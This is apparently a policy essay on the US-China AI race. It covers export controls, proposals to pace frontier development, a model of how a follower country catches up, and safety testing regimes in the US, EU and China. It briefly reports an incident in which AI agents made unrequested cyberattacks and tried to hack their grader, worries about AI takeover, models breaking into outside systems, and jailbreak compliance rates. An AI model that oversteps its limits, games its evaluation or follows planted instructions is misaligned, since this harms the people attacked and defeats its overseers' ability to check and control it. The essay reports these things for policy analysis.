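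Prices, however, have started to rise. K3's output price was more than 3.5 times its predecessor's, and DeepSeek warned customers of a large increase. 龚 cites cheaper model designs and a shortage of computing power as reasons the labs can charge more. The shortage probably matters more than any easing of rivalry, because a lab without spare chips gains little by attracting more customers and so has little reason to undercut the others. If so, American input controls helped to end a price war that the market barrier had not prevented, even as the labs kept racing on capability and investment.

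The Chinese record is strong evidence that a closed market can be highly competitive. Protection attracted many AI firms, as it did electric car makers, and they then competed for the same customers. State support may have increased their number. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that Beijing often subsidizes whole sectors instead of chosen firms, which encourages competition and reduces profits.

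The evidence can't show whether the Chinese labs would have raced even harder if ChatGPT had been sold in China. They also weren't fully isolated, since they could download Meta's Llama models and they compete with American labs abroad. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models outside China, Graylin reports, so its prices and launches are partly responses to foreign rivals. Price cuts and launch dates also don't show how long these labs tested their models.

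### The race with China as an argument

American companies often tell Washington that they are racing China, even when the rivals that most directly affect their launches are nearby American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to support its case for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead.

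Companies draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic says the United States must deny China advanced chips, and Nvidia says the United States wins by selling them there. When people can use an argument to support whatever they already wanted, its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model proved that President Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked it the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the model to justify a decision it can't have caused.

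Transformer also argues that Beijing isn't racing in the way Washington describes. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't pooled the country's computing power into one large project. However, the country's latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

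The usual reply is that self-interested people can still be right. Transformer, which argues against the race story, concedes that some who promote it have legitimate concerns. Graylin, also a critic, accepts that the security risk is real and that officials may know things the public does not. OpenAI's rating of Astra suggests that the strategic prize is real, whoever lobbies for it. Beijing could change its priorities quickly if it decided that AGI was close, and a government that waited for proof might find out too late.

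Both sides could be right, since officials may have good reason to worry about Chinese capabilities while OpenAI's product managers worry day to day about Google. Foreign competition can also lead a government to raise barriers instead of urging its labs on. In August 2026, a month after K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned whether Chinese developers were using "stolen materials," and Beijing objected to American threats of restrictions, according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026).

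The argument can still intensify the race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

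## Whether shutting a rival out gives the leader room to slow down

In two essays in the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked American labs to slow down and Washington to keep China short of chips while they did. If he is right, separating the two countries' AI industries can slow the race. Whether he is right depends on how quickly Chinese labs could catch up with American labs that had slowed, and on whether American labs would use a longer lead for safety work.

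### The case for pacing behind export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been helping to build its own successors since about the summer of 2026, and progress could soon outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

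By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. He does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
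- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments and check that they comply.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead the Chinese projects. If American labs are six months ahead, they can spend up to six extra months on safety, but eight would put China two months ahead. Export controls would allow a longer slowdown, so Amodei wants Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports.

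*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without people. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to skip safety measures before a release, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

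### Replies from Beijing, Nvidia and American critics

China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI," according to Stan, citing the Global Times. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook."

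Chinese critics also suspect a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026) raises a similar doubt from the American side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself.

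A more serious problem is that Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Associated Press report what that cooperation would look like. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The controls that give American labs room to slow down therefore make it harder to get China to slow down too.

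According to Rhodium Group's summary of his argument, Jensen Huang of Nvidia believes that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and end the chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Anthropic replies that Beijing's heavy spending, which began years before the controls, has not produced enough advanced chips. The record of China's chipmakers partly supports both sides.

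Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." Amodei says that Chinese projects would run risks that American labs are carefully preventing, and that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that it would obey Beijing. If Chinese leaders saw an overwhelming American lead coming, they might act before it became permanent, for example against Taiwan.

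These objections weaken the military argument more than the safety argument. A careless lab can cause a disaster even if its country is in second place, so the risk depends on how close the lab is to dangerous capabilities.

### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model described earlier to a leading country and a follower. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. In each month,

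follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term is what the follower gains from the leader through leakage. It is a fixed share δ of the gap, so the follower learns more the further behind it is.

A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. Suppose the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, and the leader is G ahead when it stops. The follower catches up after

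ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it works out for itself. For a follower that is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13 percent a month. The follower closes half the gap in less than four months but needs another eight to close the rest, because it slows to a fifth of its original speed by the end.

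In Gan's full calibration, where research speeds up as models improve, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader and catches up in 12 months. Gan derives the 81 percent from a six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, rather than from measurements of Chinese labs. In the simpler version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

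A follower with more computing power catches up faster. One with as much as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from abroad. In the main calibration, the follower does its own research as slowly as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, far below current estimates for China. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, two intermediate cases in the paper correspond to a follower with a little over a sixth of the leader's computing power, which catches up in 7.6 months, and one with about a fourteenth, which takes 9.1 months. Reducing the follower's share from a sixth to a fourteenth would be a major success for export controls, but it would add only about a month and a half to the time the leader could stop. That estimate leaves out the gain from a longer lag, since Gan holds the lag at six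 months in both cases.

Slowing down is easier to sustain than stopping. The leader keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main calibration, the leader could do this with less than 1 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the follower had a sixth of the leader's computing power, the minimum would be about 9 percent by the same formula. But if the leader moves more slowly than the follower, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks, even if the follower never overtakes it.

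Gan also compares ways to lengthen the 12 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, slowing its own research by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. The paper doesn't estimate what each would cost or whether it is feasible.

Unlike an input control, a barrier that only stops an American lab from selling in China affects neither part of the follower's progress. A market barrier helps the leader stay ahead only if it also stops Chinese labs from learning from American models.

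### Why some safety rules at home raise global risk

A rule can make the leading country's labs safer and still make the world more dangerous. Gan tests several rules while the follower races. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger in any month below a limit, and a research lag makes labs do their research with models that are some months old. The chance that the leader's labs cause a catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and to 68 percent under the lag. But both rules raise the total chance of catastrophe when the follower is included.

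| Rule in the leading country | Global chance of catastrophe, percent | Part caused by the follower, percentage points | Global chance if both countries finish, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both at full speed | 80 | 13 | 99 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 47 | 99 |
| Research lag | 87 | 36 | 97 |
| 5% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 31 | 86 |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 | 10 | 94 |

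The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay late, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The leader spends longer at that stage, and the follower, which has less safety knowledge, has time to catch up, so two countries run dangerous programs at once. Fixed shares of computing spread the delay over the whole period. A pause at the start lets safety knowledge build up before the dangerous stage, and the leader then resumes with more computing power than before.

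The first two columns of figures rest on the strong assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because the winner can then stop the other's program. If both countries instead run to the end, even the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower also does safety research as productively as the leader, the same pause lowers the risk to 62 percent. The follower's safety work can therefore matter more than the leader's extra months. Gan also treats the follower's program as fixed, so Beijing never slows down in response to an American slowdown. Two countries that paused together could remove far more risk, but as computing power grew, each would have less time to respond if the other cheated.

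### Closing the leaks

American labs can keep Chinese labs from learning from the weights of future American models by not publishing them. They mostly do this already, since their strongest models are closed. But they can't recall weights they have released, such as those of Meta's Llama models, and American rules can't stop Chinese labs from learning from one another's open models. The limits on Chinese models that House committee chairs have proposed would not slow Chinese labs, because they restrict what enters the United States.

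Days before Amodei's first essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. According to ABC News, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address Anthropic's complaint that Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

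It is unclear how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Labs can detect and close accounts that appear to be distilling their models, and share information about them. Anthropic also wants a law making such distillation clearly illegal, and argues that chip controls help because distillation takes computing power. But a lab can't sell access to a model without showing customers the model's answers. To stop distillation completely, it would have to keep its best models to itself and lose the revenue that pays for research.

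EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* cites a researcher's estimate that Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each supply about a third of the computing power inside China. The smuggled share is especially uncertain. Smuggling appears to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the later decline could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers got better at hiding. Higher prices for controlled chips in China suggest that supply has at least tightened. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Tougher enforcement can make smuggling more expensive, but new front companies can appear faster than regulators list the old ones.

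Rented computing may be the easiest hardware leak to reduce, because a training cluster needs thousands of chips in one place. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, a route that the November 2026 rule now restricts. On November 23, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, according to Rhodium Group. Enforcement depends on exporters knowing who the tenants are and who ultimately owns them, which a shell company can hide.

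Stolen weights or research methods could quickly erase a lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Parrack considers this a reason to slow down, because labs could use the time to improve security.

Together these measures would probably slow the leakage without stopping it. Gan's comparison suggests that security at American labs deserves as much attention as chips, because halving what the follower learns adds more time than either cut to its own research. Security is also the part American labs can do most about without Beijing's consent.

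### How large the lead is

Estimates of the capability gap vary with the method. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study of each layer of the AI industry, rated China's models on par with those of the G7 countries and their partners, but benchmark scores show a gap. Sebastian Raschka calculated from one firm's tests that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months."

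These comparisons cover only released models, so they probably understate the American lead. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. The comparisons also don't measure how long catching up would take. A Chinese lab three months behind a moving leader could need much longer than that to match one that had stopped, if most of the lab's progress came from the leader.

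The gap in computing power is much larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one. According to the tracker cited by EconoTimes, the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing and China has 10 percent, or seven to one, not counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. In July 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS expected export controls to widen the gap in capability as well, if technical trends continued. Estimates since then do not clearly show that widening. Leakage is one explanation, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes another, that Chinese labs have made up for scarce computing with better algorithms and engineering.

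Rhodium Group projects American and Chinese computing power to 2030 under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it cracks down on renting and smuggling and ends H200 licenses. The figures show how many times as much computing power the United States would have as China.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
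|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But Huang argues that strict enforcement would make China's chip output grow fast. If he is right, strict rules with fast growth would give the United States a larger lead around 2027 than lenient rules with slow growth, but both would give a ratio of five in 2030. The temporary gain could still matter a lot if the most dangerous period comes first, as Anthropic expects. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

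The first reports after the November rule suggest that scarce chips are slowing Chinese labs. In November, Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028 and said it would train its next model on Chinese chips. EconoTimes reports that Z.AI also postponed a release because of the latest restrictions. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects independent labs such as Z.AI and Moonshot to suffer most, while DeepSeek has already used Huawei chips for some of its training. These announcements cover only a few weeks, and the rule was too new to have caused all the delays. The performance of Alibaba's next model will be better evidence, because it will show how far a leading Chinese lab can get on domestic chips.

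### Whether a leader would use the time

The pacing essays treat the American lead as time that could be used to slow down, but Anthropic's May paper treats it as something to extend. In that paper's favorable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away, and American labs are still releasing models with sudden jumps in ability. Using some of those months for caution would shrink the lead.

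Parrack suggests that the leader could get around this by giving up some computing power instead of months of its lead. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. With nine times China's total computing power, the United States could use twice as much as China for capability research, keep its lead, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. A steadier pace might not slow the leader much anyway, since safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

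American labs split the country's advantage in computing, which limits how much room each has to slow down. If four equal labs divided American computing and China pooled all of its own, each lab would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese program. The labs would also have to agree on how much to hold back, since each could win customers from the others by using its full capacity.

The best example of a leader taking its time is GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it described as six months of safety work. OpenAI was then ahead of every other lab, including Google and Anthropic. Keeping China behind can't recreate that lead, because the press linked OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025 to American rivals.

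The lead over China was also longer then. Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4, so American labs could have taken the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in March 2023, but none did. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. That may be true, but American labs did not pause even when their lead over China was longest.

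Safety problems with its own models, rather than the exclusion of a rival, led OpenAI to slow down in 2026. It paused training in August, then paused again in September and cancelled a release. Kimi K3 had come out only weeks before the first pause, so OpenAI did not need a long lead to slow down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is describing his own company's conduct. Anthropic promises in its safety policy to delay when no competitor is close, but OpenAI and Google also count as competitors, so shutting China out would not trigger the promise.

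In July 2026, more than 1,100 frontier lab employees, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry could stop by itself. But a lab that slows alone loses customers to its domestic rivals, so it is reasonable for its staff to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies compete with Anthropic, later endorsed Amodei's essay.

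A longer lead over China therefore seems unlikely to slow American labs by itself. The lead would help most if Washington imposed a common limit on them, because supporters could answer the objection that the limit would give China the lead. But politicians can treat a lead as a reason to keep going. The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins."

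## How safety rules develop in separate markets

The US government could hold American labs to a common limit, but not Chinese ones. In most industries, a country's rules affect foreign firms anyway, because those firms have to meet its standards to sell there. Separate AI markets interrupt that process.

### How trade spreads rules

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 let California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met California's limits, and other states later adopted the same limits. German makers sold many cars in America, and in the 1980s they supported stricter European limits that they already knew how to meet. French and Italian makers, which sold few cars in America, opposed the stricter European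 limits.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford found a similar "Brussels effect" in European rules. It occurs only when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, customers can't move elsewhere and the product is expensive to make in several versions. Firms then follow the European rule worldwide, and may ask their own governments to adopt it so that local rivals bear the same cost. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C everywhere after an EU mandate.

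The cost of making several versions matters most for AI. Suppose a lab earns 70 at home, where the rules are loose. To sell in a strict foreign market, it must spend 5 on tests, plus 8 if it makes a separate version for that market. It could instead sell the strict version everywhere, but it would lose some home profit because the model would launch later or refuse more requests.

| Strict market is worth | Home profit lost to the strict version | Profit with one strict version everywhere | Profit with separate versions | Profit if the lab stays out |
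|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 92.2 | 87 | 70 |
| 30 | 20% | 81 | 87 | 70 |
| 10 | 4% | 72.2 | 67 | 70 |
| 10 | 20% | 61 | 67 | 70 |

A foreign rule protects a lab's home customers only when the lab loses little by following it at home too. Many rules on catastrophic misuse should meet that condition, because labs usually train one model for the whole world, and a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen gives the same result in any country. Political filters are different, because a lab can turn them on country by country.

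Labs can also easily release products at different times in different markets. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. An American lab can comply with the European rule by launching at home first and finishing its European tests later, but until then those tests don't protect its American users.

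### What a market barrier changes

If a market barrier keeps a lab from earning anything in a country with strict safety rules, the lab will stay out however little it would cost to comply. Chinese rules have had little influence on how OpenAI builds its models because it earns almost nothing in China. American rules still have some influence on Chinese labs that want American customers. The limits on Chinese models that House committee chairs recommend would reduce that influence.

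Europe could still influence American and Chinese labs, because both sell there. In the contest model with closed home markets of 30 and a shared market of 40, a strict rule in the shared market would affect every lab's largest source of revenue. Real labs depend on Europe much less than that, and the United States alone is a big enough market that an American lab can postpone a European launch.

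Trade can also weaken rules when firms tell their governments that strict standards handicap them against foreign rivals. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French lab Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act, its main AI law, for two years. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months.

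A barrier would weaken only part of that case. If Europe shut out American models, Mistral could no longer say that lightly regulated rivals were taking its European customers, but it could still say they were taking its customers in India or Brazil. Airbus would have as much reason to complain as before, because it uses AI to build aircraft that it sells worldwide.

The most common American argument against strict rules is about which country leads in AI, not about customers. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes David Sacks as writing that winning the AI race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" created by state legislatures and Washington politicians. A ban on Chinese chatbots doesn't answer that argument. Barriers therefore remove most of the pull toward stricter rules between the two countries, but only the weaker of the two main arguments for loosening them.

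### American rules

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models breaking into outside systems, which models from several of the signers had done.

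On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company will form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for the controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

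Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it carries no penalty. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it makes industry self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of safety failures, while leaving room for later laws. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start."

The federal government also tests models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) added a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models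 count as "covered," and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. But that same month the government had Anthropic's strongest models withdrawn, so developers may hesitate to treat federal requests as optional.

Outsiders can't judge how demanding these tests are. The administration finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns that foreign developers may not want to hand models to an American signals intelligence agency. Alibaba, for example, seems unlikely to do so. The alert warns that this reluctance could drive American and foreign AI further apart.

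Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims.

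Here the California effect has worked much as Vogel described. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, with amendments that brought it closer to California's (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds annual audits by independent third parties (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice. They spread even though Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. In California, however, tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

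### European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including with tests in which people try to make it misbehave.

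A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that follows it has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model at release. It also generally brings in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese lab.

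Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

### Chinese rules

China tests public chatbots before release more systematically than the United States or the EU, but mostly for different things. Before a chatbot service can register, its provider must show that the service meets security requirements, which became a national standard in 2025. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

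The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so a lab can't pass by making a chatbot that refuses every difficult question. The provider or an outside assessor runs these tests, and officials then test the service themselves. A service that fails can't launch, and regulators can suspend one that later breaks the rules.

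China addresses catastrophic AI risks mainly in guidance that carries no penalties. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments to test their models adversarially and set up safety teams.

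| | What is tested | By whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: the Accord | Controls on cyber, biological, chemical and model-behavior risks | Company, then an auditor it hires | During training and use | None |
| US: federal testing | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | CAISI and the NSA | Before release, if the developer agrees | None |
| US: state laws | Catastrophic risks, as the developer's own framework defines its tests | Developer; independent auditors in Illinois | Summary at release, incident reports after | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
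| EU | Four systemic risks under the code | Developer, usually with independent evaluators | Before release and throughout use | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue; withdrawal |
| China: public services | Political and other harmful content, accuracy | Provider or assessor, then regulators | Before release and during use | No launch; suspension |
| China: commitments | Broad, including adversarial tests | Company | Company decides | None |

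### Whether norms diverge

Researchers at South China Normal University compared policy documents, chips, patents, publications and the benchmark scores of 13 models. Their study, published in *Artificial Intelligence & Environment*, found that the United States, China and Europe are moving apart in AI and risk ending up with incompatible systems for certifying safety (summarized in ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*). The data show that the regions have different priorities, but not how carefully any lab tests for dangerous behavior.

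In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks for managing severe risks. Nine were American and none was Chinese, although Zhipu (now Z.AI) had promised to publish one when it signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The closest Chinese equivalent was a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

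The laboratory also tested American and Chinese models against the framework, using a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line in any area. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. American labs' frameworks use much the same method of setting thresholds and testing models against them.

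Also in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 call for a pause, graded eight companies' safety practices. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.AI got a D and Alibaba a D−. The grades thus varied almost as much among the American companies as between the American and Chinese ones. The graders relied mainly on public information, so a Chinese lab that tests its models but reports the results only to its regulator would get too low a grade.

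In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8 percent. CAISI also found that agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI's choice of models and attacks deserves scrutiny because the US government wants customers to avoid Chinese AI, but the choice of tests alone probably does not explain such a large gap.

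An earlier test by the networking company Cisco suggests that a model's country of origin is only part of the explanation, and that the choices of individual labs matter a great deal. In January 2025, Cisco used an automated jailbreaking method to try 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 answered all of them, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model answered 96 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 26 percent. All these models are now old.

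Differences in what the rules cover are easier to see. Chinese regulators check whether a chatbot will criticize the Communist Party, and American law does not restrict such criticism. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate official Chinese narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The US government is also concerned with political content. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of "ideological neutrality." A lab could spend months on political tests without learning whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

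On catastrophic misuse alone, the record up to late 2025 shows weaker safeguards and much less disclosure at Chinese labs than at the three leading American ones. It does not show that market barriers caused the difference. Meta and xAI compete directly with Anthropic and Google in the United States, yet they got about the same grade as DeepSeek.

### Signs of convergence

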